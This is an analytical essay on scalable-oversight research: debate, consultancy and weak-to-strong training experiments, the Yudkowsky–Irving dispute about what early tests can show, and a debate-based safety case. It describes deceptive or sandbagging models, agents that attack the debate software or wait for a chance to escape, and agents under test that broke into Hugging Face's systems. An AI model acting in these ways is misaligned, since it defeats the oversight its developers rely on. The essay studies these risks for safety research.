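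However, both analyses looked only at debates that the judge got wrong, which is where the honest debater's failures turn up. A liar's missed opportunities would be in the debates that the judge got right, as the 2023 study acknowledges. Its debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up on them too easily, in which case part of the judges' high accuracy came from the liars' mistakes. Such mistakes are hard to spot, because the analyst has to invent a better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it.

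Weak debaters could bias results in either direction, so a proponent who uses their weakness to explain a null result must accept that it also makes a positive result less secure. The reply can also be made after any experiment, since no debater will ever play perfectly and a proponent can always ask for a stronger one.

The reply can be tested if it is stated as a trend. Khan and colleagues predicted that stronger debaters would bring non-expert judges to higher accuracy. Researchers can check this by making debaters more persuasive and measuring the judge's accuracy. If accuracy stays flat or falls, the reply is no longer convincing. They have to strengthen both sides together, because Irving and colleagues warned that a much stronger agent may be able to lie in ways that its opponent cannot refute.

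### Models that are not trying to deceive

Most models in these experiments had been through RLHF, which rewards them for being helpful and honest. Khan and colleagues say that this gives the models "a propensity for honesty" and that it is unclear whether debate would suit deceptive models. Before optimisation, their consultants argued well for correct answers and badly for wrong ones. When the team selected and refined arguments for persuasiveness, the consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than correct ones, and the judges became less accurate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) similarly reports that debaters are less persuasive when assigned a side they do not believe.

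This difference makes tests too easy. If judges learn nothing from a debate in which the dishonest side lies reluctantly and badly, they are unlikely to learn more when it lies willingly and well. The reply therefore cannot explain a null result against the direct-answer baseline, and it makes positive results weaker evidence.

The one exception concerns consultancy. A consultant who lies badly rarely misleads the judge, so the judge does well without an opponent and debate can add little, as in the 2024 code pilots.

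The experiments may also be too harsh a test of the proposal. In the 2018 scheme the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither agent has to lie. Experimenters assign one debater to the wrong answer because they need a liar to test against. If training on the game did teach both agents to be honest, the finished system would give fewer wrong answers than the judge's error rate in these tests suggests. But this depends on honest agents winning during training, which is the point in dispute.

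"Trying to deceive" can also mean more than arguing for an assigned falsehood, since a system with aims of its own might not play the game at all. Irving and colleagues considered an agent that attacks the debate software so that both copies win forever, and an agent that behaves well until its first successful attack frees it. Engels and colleagues (2025) list as a limitation that their debate experiments assume both debaters will "faithfully engage". Burns and colleagues make a comparable assumption about weak-to-strong training. Their plan starts from a base model, which has been trained only to predict text, and they assume that such a model will be very intelligent but have no long-term goals, and so will not be deceptive. They do not regard their assumptions as valid by default.

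Researchers can already test the narrower kind of deception by using models without honesty training or by training models to win debates with false answers. If debate is robust, it should keep its advantage over direct answering in these tests. Researchers cannot use these methods to test a model that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested.

### Small capability gaps

The reply about gaps is strongest where there is no gap between judge and debaters, as when Gemini 1.5 Pro judged debates between copies of itself and had the same information they did. A judge cannot gain much from advisers who know only what it already knows.

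The same holds for very small gaps. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time alone, and the debaters, answering for themselves, are right 73% of the time. Then a perfect debate could add about three points. On 128 questions, the number Kenton's team took from each dataset, chance typically moves the judge's score by about four points either way, so the experiment would probably miss even a perfect debate. If the debaters were right 95% of the time, debate could add up to 25 points, and a null result would be much harder to explain away.

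Widening the gap gives the debaters more to contribute, but it also makes their arguments harder for the judge to follow and their lies harder to detect. So if a scheme has room to help at a small gap and still fails, a larger gap alone gives no reason to expect better. A proponent would need to explain why the judge's task becomes easier as the debaters pull further ahead. A gain at a small gap is also less reassuring than it looks, because the judge may not be able to follow the arguments at a larger one.

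The theory gives no such explanation. In the theorem, a simple judge can supervise unlimited debaters, so a small gap between judge and debaters ought to be an easy case. Irving and colleagues infer from the theorem that real judges must be above some threshold of ability for debate to be limited mainly by the debaters' ability, and they say that experiments must show whether people are above it.

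That threshold affects how to interpret the poor results of Gemma 7B, which Kenton and colleagues set aside because the judge was probably too weak. That is reasonable if Gemma 7B falls below the threshold and people do not. But a proponent who excuses one null result because the gap was too small and another because the judge was too weak needs an independent way to determine where people stand relative to a superhuman debater. Otherwise, people may also be too weak to judge such a debater, and debate would fail for the same reason.

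*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) also identifies an error in weak-to-strong training that a wider gap would not obviously remove. Its theoretical analysis treats a language model as a mixture of hidden "concepts", or ways of producing an answer. Before alignment, the strong model uses these in the wrong proportions. The weak teacher's labels reflect the right proportions but carry the teacher's own biases. Under these assumptions, a strong model trained on the weak labels keeps an error that more data cannot remove. An error also remains if the strong model first rewrites the labels. In an accompanying experiment on school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models.

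Somerstep and colleagues do not vary the size of the gap between teacher and student, and they show that a better procedure exists in principle, though it may not be practical. Still, the error they derive from weak training depends on the biases of the two models. Making the student stronger while keeping the same teacher would not by itself remove the teacher's bias.

The reply helps Burns and colleagues less than it helps defenders of debate. They plan to align the first model that can do alignment research and have it align stronger ones. They assume that this first model will be only moderately superhuman, for example by a gap equivalent to at most 10,000 times the supervisor's training compute. They describe that gap as similar to the range they studied, which extended to a factor of ten million. The main difference they see between their experiments and the future case is that the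 supervised system will be above human level, not that the gap will be larger.

Researchers can test the reply by holding the debaters fixed, using weaker and weaker judges, and measuring what share of the possible improvement the scheme achieves. If the reply is right, that share will hold steady or grow as the gap between debaters and judges widens.

### What Burns and colleagues say differs from the real problem

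Burns and colleagues name two main differences between their experiments and the supervision of a superhuman model, and they expect both to make their results look too good.

The first is how easily the student can imitate its supervisor's mistakes. A future model trained on human text will probably predict very well what people think and say. If people then train it on their judgements, it may reproduce those judgements, errors included. GPT-4 had no comparable practice at predicting the errors of a GPT-2-level model, so it could more easily avoid copying them.

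To measure how much this could matter, Burns and colleagues ran a simplified experiment in which they changed the kind of mistakes in the weak labels but kept the labels equally accurate. When the student could predict the mistakes exactly, it improved very little on its teacher. When the mistakes were random, it did much better than its teacher, because random errors average out. In a more extreme version, they put the weak model's answer in every prompt, so the student could simply copy it. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With their best method for these tasks, which adds a training term that encourages confident predictions, it fell from around 0.8 to about 0.05. The real case may be less extreme, but in this experiment almost the whole effect depended on the teacher being hard to imitate.

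The second difference is that human-level knowledge was already in the training data. GPT-4 had probably read questions much like those in the tests, along with good answers. Superhuman knowledge will not be written down anywhere, so a model may hold it in a form that is harder to draw out. Somewhat reassuringly, Burns and colleagues found some weak-to-strong generalisation without such exposure. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise vision models that had learned from images without labels, and these models still closed about half of the gap.

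Both differences make the tests too easy, so neither can excuse a poor result, and Burns and colleagues did not use them that way. Their weakest results came from predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task central to RLHF. Even with extra training on the text of the replies and a "cheating" step that used the correct answers to decide when to stop training, PGR reached only 30–40%. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

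They also propose checking the differences by testing whether results look similar when people with a third-grade education supervise the strongest current models.

### Model judges and untrained debaters

Proponents also point out that many experiments use a small model as the judge, which can bias the result in either direction. Khan and colleagues found that people judged more accurately than models under every protocol, which suggests that experiments with model judges understate what debate can do. Kenton and colleagues suspected that their judges lacked practice at judging, which would have the same effect. But using model judges can also exaggerate debate's lead over consultancy. According to Michael, the AI judge in Khan's experiments believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which left a great deal for an opponent to correct. Proponents also point to human weaknesses that these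 tests do not measure. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. The 2023 study could not test this because, as it notes, its judges began with no strong opinion about the story.

Most of these tests are also inference-only, meaning that the models are told to debate but are not trained on the judge's verdicts. Michael points out that such tests show a supervisor becoming more accurate, whereas the aim is to train more truthful models. Training could improve on prompting. Kenton and colleagues suggest, for instance, that trained debaters might learn to use later rounds to attack their opponent's earlier arguments. Training could also make things worse because, unlike prompting, it gives models an incentive to find the judge's blind spots. Irving and colleagues described another risk, that both agents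 become honest and forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, and then one starts lying again and wins for a while. A test without training cannot detect this. Researchers have since run tests with training, including *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

### Which way each difference biases a test

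| Difference from the target conditions | Likely bias | Can it explain a null result? | Does it weaken a positive result? | What a proponent should predict now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak debaters | Either way | Yes, if the honest side is the weaker one | Yes, if the liar is the weaker one | Judges become more accurate as both debaters improve |
| Models not trying to deceive | Too easy | Only against consultancy | Yes | The gain over direct answering survives skilled liars |
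| Small capability gap | Too harsh with no room for improvement, otherwise probably too easy | Only if the debaters know little more than the judge | Yes, since the judge could still follow the arguments | The share of available improvement holds as the judge gets weaker |
| Model judge in place of a person | Either way | Partly | Yes, since people have other weaknesses | People do at least as well, including on questions where they hold strong views |
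| Inference-only test | Either way | Yes | Yes | Training on the judge's verdicts raises accuracy and keeps it up |
| Weak-to-strong: mistakes the student finds hard to imitate | Too easy | No | Yes | Gains survive when the student can predict its teacher's mistakes |
| Weak-to-strong: human knowledge in the training data | Too easy | No | Yes | Gains survive on skills that the training text does not show |

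A proponent can make a prediction for every row, and researchers can test most of these predictions on current models. The exceptions are the rows that require a model that deceives only when it expects to succeed or a debater that is better than people at reasoning in general. A proponent who says only a test with all the target conditions would count has made no prediction that anyone can check before the superhuman system exists.

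Burns and colleagues, by contrast, said it would count against their approach if it never brought any practical benefit with current models. They added that such a benefit would not be enough to show that the method works on superintelligence.

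## Yudkowsky and Irving on whether early tests can settle the question

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has warned about superintelligent AI for more than twenty years, goes further than Burns and colleagues. He thinks no experiment on weak systems can show that a scheme is safe to rely on, because the first AI able to kill everyone will differ from every system researchers have tested, and nobody will get a second attempt. Geoffrey Irving, one of the three people who proposed debate in 2018, thinks researchers can justify more confidence than Yudkowsky allows before such an AI exists. He would list the assumptions behind a scheme, test the ones that can be tested on current systems, and prove what follows from the assumptions.

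Yudkowsky and Irving argued for 90 minutes in August 2026 at ILIAD III, a conference in Berkeley on mathematical approaches to alignment. gustaf published the exchange as *Transcript* (2026) on the forum LessWrong that November. They began by taking turns stating beliefs the other might reject, and each showed how strongly he disagreed by the height of his hand. Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the task of aligning a superintelligent AI, to be beyond the reach of current human institutions. Irving signalled strong disagreement. They then discussed Irving's new research organisation, Resolution, followed by scalable oversight in depth. Both have also explained their reasoning in writing.

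### Yudkowsky's case from projects that allow one attempt

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), argues mostly from engineering and military history. One of his examples is NASA's Mars Observer probe, launched in September 1992 at a cost of $813 million. Controllers lost contact with it after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour had leaked through a valve, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics, had flown earlier probes and could test hardware in a vacuum chamber, but a test on Earth could not faithfully reproduce a slow leak over eleven months in zero gravity.

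Yudkowsky grants that the earlier probes and tests helped and says the mission would have failed sooner without them. But he argues that NASA's knowledge did not carry over reliably enough to a new probe in new conditions.

In his military example, experience did harm. From 1929 France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts that would have served it very well in the First World War. French planners left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected a German army to take at least three days to cross it, and more probably a week, which would give them time to bring up troops. In 1940 the Germans crossed too quickly for that, and France had no chance to rebuild its defences and try again.

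When applied to AI, the argument starts from the fact that researchers can only run experiments that humanity would survive if they went wrong. The AI in such an experiment is too weak to kill everyone, and if it reasons correctly it knows this. Researchers must therefore base their theory of how to survive a stronger AI entirely on evidence from weaker ones. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion. Even if the person is the same in both cases, they can work out when stealing is worthwhile.

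Yudkowsky anticipates the reply that humanity will get many attempts, since most errors with AI will be small. He answers that a project can be impossible to repeat as a whole even if people can repeat its parts. A shoe company, for example, can redesign its shoe many times but usually gets only one chance to succeed as a business. Others hope that several superintelligences would restrain any one that went rogue. Yudkowsky thinks the superintelligences would do better by bargaining with one another and leaving humans out of the deal. Whether or not he is right, the plan to have them police each other would have to work the first time.

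The argument applies directly to the agent that Irving and colleagues worried about, which behaves well until it can attack the debate software. Thousands of honest debates between models that cannot attack it would give little evidence about a model that can.

### What a good result can still show

Good results on current models have some value even on Yudkowsky's assumptions, but there is a limit to what they can show.

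Suppose a scheme is sound, has a flaw that tests on weak systems can reveal, or has a flaw that appears only once the AI is dangerous. Suppose also that a sound scheme always passes a test, a scheme with a detectable flaw passes half the time, and a scheme with a late flaw always passes because the test lacks the conditions that expose the flaw. An optimist and a pessimist both give the detectable flaw a 50% chance. The optimist gives a sound scheme 20% and a late flaw 30%, while the pessimist gives them 2% and 48%. The figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

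| Probability that the scheme is sound | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 20% | 2% |
| After one pass | 27% | 2.7% |
| After five passes | 39% | 3.9% |
| After any number of passes | At most 40% | At most 4% |

Passing tests doubles each person's confidence that the scheme is sound, but once the tests have ruled out the detectable flaw, further passes don't raise it. The tests don't change the odds that the scheme is sound rather than bound to fail late. The optimist and the pessimist can agree about every experiment, yet the optimist remains ten times as confident in the scheme, because they started with different views about late flaws.

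This also limits the odds calculation for harsh tests, where a success multiplied the odds in favour of debate by four. That figure holds only if the test would probably have exposed whatever is wrong with debate. A harsh test is good at exposing flaws such as a judge who cannot follow arguments, but it does not expose a flaw that depends on the debaters' ability to escape.

The evidence from bad results isn't limited in this way unless the test was harsher than the real conditions, so someone who agrees with Yudkowsky can give failures more weight than successes without being inconsistent.

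Yudkowsky, like the proponents of debate, faces the question of what result would change his mind. His essay names no experiment that would, but it does offer a standard, which is that good engineers attempt only projects that established science strongly implies would work if nothing surprising happened. An aerospace engineer would refuse to build a contagious virus that stops ageing, because nobody has a good enough theory of what the finished virus would look like. Yudkowsky thinks people understand the inside of a language model even less well than they understand ageing. So a much better theory of how models think could in principle change his assessment, but a high score for debate on a set of reading questions could not.

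One commenter on the essay replied that nearly everyone accepts that there will be a first critical attempt and that earlier experiments teach something. The commenter said the real disagreement is about how much of the lesson carries over, and did not think the essay's arguments could settle that. If a kind of misalignment appears early, researchers can study it, and if it appears late, people may be able to get a great deal of safety work out of AI systems before it does. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano similarly accepted that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejected the view that they can learn nothing from earlier failures. Yudkowsky denies ever having held that view.

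Yudkowsky's own examples support the commenter to some extent. He says that space probes succeed more often than not, so careful engineers do manage to apply what they learn from tests to conditions they could not fully reproduce. Losing one probe in three would be expensive for a space agency, but the same failure rate would be intolerable if a failure killed everyone. The engineers also had the advantage of knowing the physics. The space probe comparison is therefore good evidence that tests cannot give enough confidence, but it does little to show that they give almost none.

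Both sides can cite a recent incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company Hugging Face and took over the computers running their evaluation. Christiano and Wiblin report that Christiano thinks the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except mainly that the agents did not come to see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Experimenters can point out that the agents failed in an alarming way while people could still investigate and respond. Yudkowsky's supporters can reply that if the agents had also taken those two missing steps, there might have been no investigation.

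### Carrying safe behaviour over to dangerous situations

Evan Hubinger, who leads work on stress-testing alignment at the AI company Anthropic, has a milder version of the worry. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he wrote that most current language models are fairly well aligned, with some problems, but that he remains very worried about future ones. He thinks the hard part is still to come. Researchers can now usually tell whether a model's output is good by reading it, but he expects them to lose that ability as models overtake them. He also thinks training models on long real-world tasks may reward them for acquiring power.

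Hubinger's view implies that we should expect current models to behave roughly as well as they do whether alignment turns out to be easy or hard. He still recommends further work on scalable oversight, as well as experiments in which researchers deliberately build a model with a particular failure and study it. These experiments can provide evidence about flaws that appear late, because the researchers create the flaw instead of waiting for it to appear.

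The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has given the most detailed account of how people might get from safe tests to dangerous use. He calls a situation safe if the AI has no real chance of succeeding at rogue behaviour, and dangerous if it does. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, presents the technical side of an approach that he had set out in an essay a month earlier. It has four steps:

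1. Make sure that the AI follows instructions in safe situations, using accurate evaluations of its behaviour.
2. Make sure that it is not faking, which would mean following instructions only because it expects this to serve some other aim.
3. Study how its behaviour generalises between safe situations, until there is good reason to be confident that it will still follow instructions in dangerous ones.
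4. Give it instructions that rule out rogue behaviour in those situations.

Debate, amplification and weak-to-strong training mostly serve the first step, since they are ways of evaluating work that people cannot evaluate unaided. Even if debate worked perfectly in an experiment, most of Carlsmith's problem would therefore remain unsolved. It would also be unfair to criticize debate for not making a model trustworthy by itself when the stakes rise.

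Carlsmith and Yudkowsky differ most on the third step. Carlsmith agrees that the move to dangerous situations leaves no room for mistakes, but he thinks people can study generalisation. Researchers could train a model in one kind of situation, predict how it will behave in a very different one, and check. If their predictions held across many such changes, they would have some reason to trust their method of predicting. Yudkowsky objects that the last change is far larger than any researchers can rehearse. He thinks it would be absurd to claim that the move to superintelligence is a smaller change than the move from NASA's laboratories to space.

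A better answer to the comparison with the ten-dollar loan is that testers can offer larger temptations. Someone who repays ten dollars but would steal a billion already has the motive to steal, and a small loan doesn't reveal it because the borrower sees that ten dollars isn't worth the trouble. Researchers can give a model what looks like a real opportunity to escape or cheat unobserved, and see whether it takes it. If the model resists a wide range of these opportunities, anyone who still thinks it is waiting for a better one has to suppose that it recognised all of them as tests. This evidence weakens as models get better at recognising tests, and it would be weakest for a superhuman model.

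In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith also distinguished the case where a single AI could take over alone from the case where many AIs could do so only together. If no single system could succeed, a disaster would require several to go wrong at once, and testers could first look for signs of coordination between weaker systems. This gives less protection the more training the systems share, because a flaw in one is then likely to be in all of them.

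### The debate safety case

Irving agrees with part of Yudkowsky's diagnosis. In an interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026, he described a "phase shift" as models pass human intelligence. Until then, people can usually tell whether a model's work is good and correct it, but afterward models will increasingly determine the feedback used to train their successors. He thought the AI companies' plans might still work after that shift, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would.

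Irving co-founded Resolution in response. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers who believed that "alignment is not on track" had launched the organization, then called Sequent. Its founders came from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where Irving had been chief scientist, and from Timaeus, a research group that works on the theory of how neural networks learn. Its stated aim is "higher confidence" in the methods used to align superintelligence.

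*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025), which Irving co-wrote while he was at AISI, shows what this approach involves. A safety case is a structured argument, with stated assumptions and evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The one in the paper concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The developers use debate to train the agent to be honest, and continue training it while it works. The argument rests on four claims, which current experiments can test to different degrees.

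| Claim | What an experiment today could find against it | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has become good at the debate game | Models can hold back during training, and developers can neither notice nor prevent it | Whether a superhuman model could hold back more subtly |
| An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest | A dishonest strategy wins against every honest debater that researchers can produce | Dishonest strategies that only a superhuman debater would discover |
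| The agent does not become much less honest in use | Honesty falls on new kinds of work faster than continued training restores it | An agent that waits for a rare opportunity |
| The setting can tolerate some errors | A few bad results are enough to ruin an important project | Kinds of harm that nobody thought to look for |

The first claim requires what Hilton and colleagues call exploration guarantees. Reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that the model tries. A model that never tries an honest argument will never learn that the argument wins, and a model could deliberately avoid the argument to preserve its current aims. Researchers can build models that do this and test whether training overcomes it.

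The second claim is the closest to the experiments on reading questions and code, and the one researchers can most directly refute. They don't need to build a superhuman AI to do so, because one dishonest strategy that no able honest debater can beat would be enough. The claim also depends on the human judges. If they wrongly answer the simple questions at the end of a debate, training will reward the wrong side, so Hilton and colleagues list good human input among their conditions. Testing whether trained models learn to exploit the judge requires experiments on training.

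The third claim includes a reply to one of Yudkowsky's objections to mathematical guarantees. Yudkowsky says that statistical guarantees fail for space probes because engineers test a probe in different conditions from those in which they use it. Hilton and colleagues propose to keep training the agent on the work it does in use, so that training also covers those conditions. They claim only that this is enough when the stakes are low, meaning that a few bad actions cannot cause a disaster. The fourth claim is that the stakes are low in the research setting.

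Much then depends on how errors arrive. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks a day and 200 corrupted results would spoil a project. An agent that is dishonest on a random 1% of tasks would take 20 days to spoil the project, giving the developers that long to notice and correct it. An agent that suddenly became dishonest on every task would take less than five hours. The safety case is much stronger against the first kind of failure than the second, which is the kind Yudkowsky fears.

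He also gives an example of a correction mechanism that failed. NASA built the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio, so that engineers could repair faults after it reached Mars. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, and the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, and NASA never regained contact. The safety case relies on continued training to correct the AI, as NASA relied on the radio link to correct Viking. An agent that does AI research could damage that training, deliberately or accidentally, because AI researchers work on the software that trains AI systems.

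Dividing the argument into claims shows researchers which claim is in doubt when an experiment goes badly, and makes it harder to blame some unstated condition instead. But the argument needs all four claims to be true. Someone who is 90% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 66% sure of all four. Testing the claims one at a time can also miss failures that arise from their combination, as when a model holds back in training and later turns dishonest for the same underlying reason.

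### Obfuscated arguments

Experiments with people have already refuted one assumption behind debate. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, had people debate questions, such as physics problems, that the human judges lacked the expertise to answer. They wrote up the work in 2020, and *Debate update* gives the main result.

Early on, dishonest debaters got away with vague wording and with changing a term's meaning partway through. Barnes and Christiano responded by letting each debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy cannot see how the argument later developed, so it has trouble giving answers that fit a definition changed since then. This and several other revisions improved the protocol, but the debaters then found a strategy that none of the revisions stopped. A dishonest debater could make a long argument with a fatal error somewhere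 in it, and the honest debater, who knew the conclusion was false, could not locate the error.

An example from arithmetic shows why this is serious. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. Bob has run a fast test that proves it is not, but does not reveal any factor. Alice divides the range of possible factors into ten parts and says that each part contains none. At least one of her ten statements is false, but no known method would let Bob find out which in a reasonable time. If only one is false and he has to guess, he has a 90% chance of challenging a true one and losing.

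If the judge insists that Bob point to the mistake, Alice wins with a false claim. But if the judge accepts "there must be a mistake somewhere", a dishonest Bob can use the same words to defeat any long, correct argument.

This contradicted Irving and colleagues' assumption that a disagreement would narrow to simpler and simpler disputes until the judge could settle one directly. In their prime-counting example it does, because Bob has unlimited computing power and can recount each half of the range. The theorem assumes debaters have that power, but neither people nor real AI systems do. An honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the flawed step.

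Barnes and Christiano had no solution, and they warned that the problem might limit amplification as well as debate. Amplification also relies on people or models checking small pieces of a large argument, and each piece can look sound even when the whole is wrong. The finding damaged the case for both schemes, which Christiano had helped propose.

The episode bears on Yudkowsky's argument because people discovered the problem of obfuscated arguments years before any superhuman debater existed. Such arguments take skill to construct, so they look like a flaw that would appear only with very capable systems. People found the flaw early by putting able human debaters on the dishonest side and paying attention to how they won. In the terms of the earlier calculation, they moved a possible failure from the late group to the detectable one. This kind of search can change the ratio of sound schemes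 to late failures, which further successes on ordinary tests cannot do. But researchers have to think of the failure, or stumble on it, while the debaters are still people.

In June 2025, five weeks after the safety case had listed a solution to obfuscated arguments among its conditions, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a smaller claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. In the factor example, Bob can give every part of the range a 90% chance of containing no factor. If Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, she can't identify any estimate as too high or too low. The proof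 shows that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent, but it needs a new assumption called stability, which means that the overall answer must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. A chain of 1,000 steps, each 99.9% likely and independent, is only 37% likely to hold as a whole, so a small misjudgement of each step would change the verdict. Irving also requires that the prover know how to answer the smaller claims correctly. Otherwise, he says, one could rewrite a problem in an artificial mathematical form that always appears to have plenty of independent evidence.

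The repair narrows the scheme's guarantee, so it is more than an excuse. The new protocol offers no guarantee for unstable arguments, and researchers can look for important questions that depend on them. If most hard questions in alignment research turned out to need long, fragile chains of reasoning, the repair would be of little use for the purpose Hilton and colleagues have in mind.

Irving says that later scalable oversight experiments, on debate and other methods, have been "too underpowered in various ways" to detect the problem. If dishonest debaters could win with an obfuscated argument on one question in 20, and the judge would otherwise have answered those questions correctly, the judge's accuracy would fall by five percentage points. Scores on Kenton and colleagues' 128-question sets vary by nearly that much by chance, so the loss would be hard to distinguish from noise. Most debaters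 in those studies were also models that had not been trained to build such arguments, so the true loss may have been close to zero.

A positive result from such a study therefore cannot show that a protocol resists obfuscated arguments, and a null result cannot show that these arguments caused the failure. Irving hopes to see more debate experiments with people and new question sets designed to bring out the problem. Researchers could also test stability directly by taking arguments that experts already make, shifting the probability of each step slightly, and counting how often the conclusion changes.

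## Were the debaters too weak?

Proponents blame disappointing results on weak debaters, among other things, and this is the easiest of their explanations to test. If weak debaters are to blame, judges should do better as debaters improve. This prediction has generally held when the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot. When nothing is hidden from the judge, it has held for some pairs of models and failed for others. One recent study proposes a way to tell in advance which pairs will benefit.

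### Human debaters and GPT-4, 2023

The NYU team behind *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* compared strong and weak debaters on the same task. It recruited 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates from the university's debate team, to argue about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. It then gave the arguing to GPT-4 and kept human judges. Over 413 sessions, the judges were right this often:

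| Who argued | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

When people argued, having an opponent raised accuracy by ten points (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 argued, it made no detectable difference.

GPT-4 was a poor debater on three measures. It quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did. In its debates, 35% of the quoted text repeated an earlier quotation, compared with 3% for people. Judges rated GPT-4 1.6 and people 2.5 on a five-point scale for how well each side answered the other.

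GPT-4 was also bad at deceiving judges. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time, which left little for an opponent to correct. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%), perhaps because a badly told lie is easy to recognise.

The team suggested that debate had not helped with GPT-4 because the model could not yet argue or deceive as well as people can. It also predicted that as debaters and consultants become more skilled, judges will do better with debate and worse with consultancy.

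The team's own figures fit this trend but are weak evidence for it. Accuracy was six points higher in debate and six points lower in consultancy when people argued instead of GPT-4, but neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison was also not well controlled, because the team added GPT-4 only in the last two months of a seven-month experiment, and the group of participants changed over those seven months.

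### More persuasive models, 2024

Three months later, Khan and colleagues published a much better test of the trend. They built 20 debaters of different strengths from four language models. To strengthen a model, they either had it write as many as 32 versions of each argument and let another model pick the most persuasive, or had it revise its argument after reading criticism. Neither method used the correct answers.

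The 20 debaters then played a tournament, which gave each an Elo rating based on how often it persuaded the judge. Finally, each debater argued against a copy of itself on a separate set of questions. The more persuasive the debaters were, the more often the judge chose the right answer.

This happened because persuasiveness helped the honest side more. Debaters generally had a higher Elo rating when they argued for the correct answer than for the wrong one, and the difference grew as they became more persuasive. A debater with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time, and one with a 200-point lead wins 76%, so a growing lead for the honest copy makes the judge more accurate. With consultancy, the trend was the opposite, as the NYU team had predicted.

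Human judges were right 88% of the time with the most persuasive debaters, 78% with a consultant and 60% alone. Julian Michael, who had led the NYU experiment, told Quanta Magazine that Khan's team had made the models "good enough at debating that you could start to see some results".

The prediction came true here, but part of the improvement probably came from better quotations rather than better arguments. Stronger debaters quoted more text that the verification tool could confirm, and GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model, invented fewer quotations than the others. When Khan and colleagues limited some debates to quotations and others to arguments, AI judges did best with quotations alone, worse with both, and worst with arguments alone.

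Kenton and colleagues also found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though by a smaller margin, on a wider set of tasks. In most of these tasks, the judge could see all the information the debaters could.

### Letting the consultant choose its side

Debate's apparent advantage over consultancy depends on whether the consultant is forced to defend wrong answers. In *Open consultancy* (2024), the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger objected to the usual practice of assigning the consultant a side at random. He proposed a stronger baseline, in which the consultant chooses its own side and training rewards it for convincing the judge. After training, the consultant's choice is the final answer.

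Roger argued that this could work even with an AI whose goal is to mislead. If the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood, a consultant trained to be as convincing as possible will argue for the truth.

An example shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose a model picks the right answer 80% of the time, and the judge believes a consultant 90% of the time, whatever it argues. (The second figure is roughly what Michael reported for the AI judge in Khan's experiments, and the others are invented.)

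- If the experimenters assign the consultant's side at random, the judge is right 90% of the time when the consultant is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. The average is 50%.
- If the consultant argues for the answer it thinks correct, the judge is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% of the time, or 74%.

A debate that brought the judge to 70% would beat the forced consultant by 20 points and lose to the free one by four.

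If the debaters were too weak, debate's lead over consultancy should grow as models become more persuasive. The forced baseline also exaggerates this trend. A more persuasive consultant misleads more judges when forced to lie, so the lead would grow even if debate itself did not improve. Debate did improve in Khan's experiments, but that explains only part of the widening gap.

Roger expected a trained open consultant to beat debate in some cases. In one of his simplified models, true arguments are slightly more convincing than false ones on average, but the judge's reactions are very noisy. If true arguments have an average strength of 1 and false ones −1, and both vary by about 10 from case to case, a judge who picks the stronger of two arguments is right about 56% of the time. A consultant that has learned which side does better on average always chooses the truth. Roger gave a 70% chance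 that open consultancy would beat both debate and ordinary consultancy on the story questions if developers trained the consultant by reinforcement learning.

Two replies to his post defended the usual design. A researcher who had worked on such experiments explained that assigning answers at random makes methods comparable. If a model chooses its own answer and is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by always trusting it, without supervising anything. The researcher added that trained debaters would choose their answers too, so the fair comparison for open consultancy is a debate in which the debaters choose.

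Another commenter doubted Roger's main assumption. A person who doesn't know the mathematics might find an argument that the square root of 3 is rational as convincing as one that it is irrational if they hear only one of them, but in a debate they can compare the two. Where false arguments are as convincing as true ones, a free consultant that wants to mislead can always do so, while a forced consultant is assigned the truth half the time. Roger acknowledged this case.

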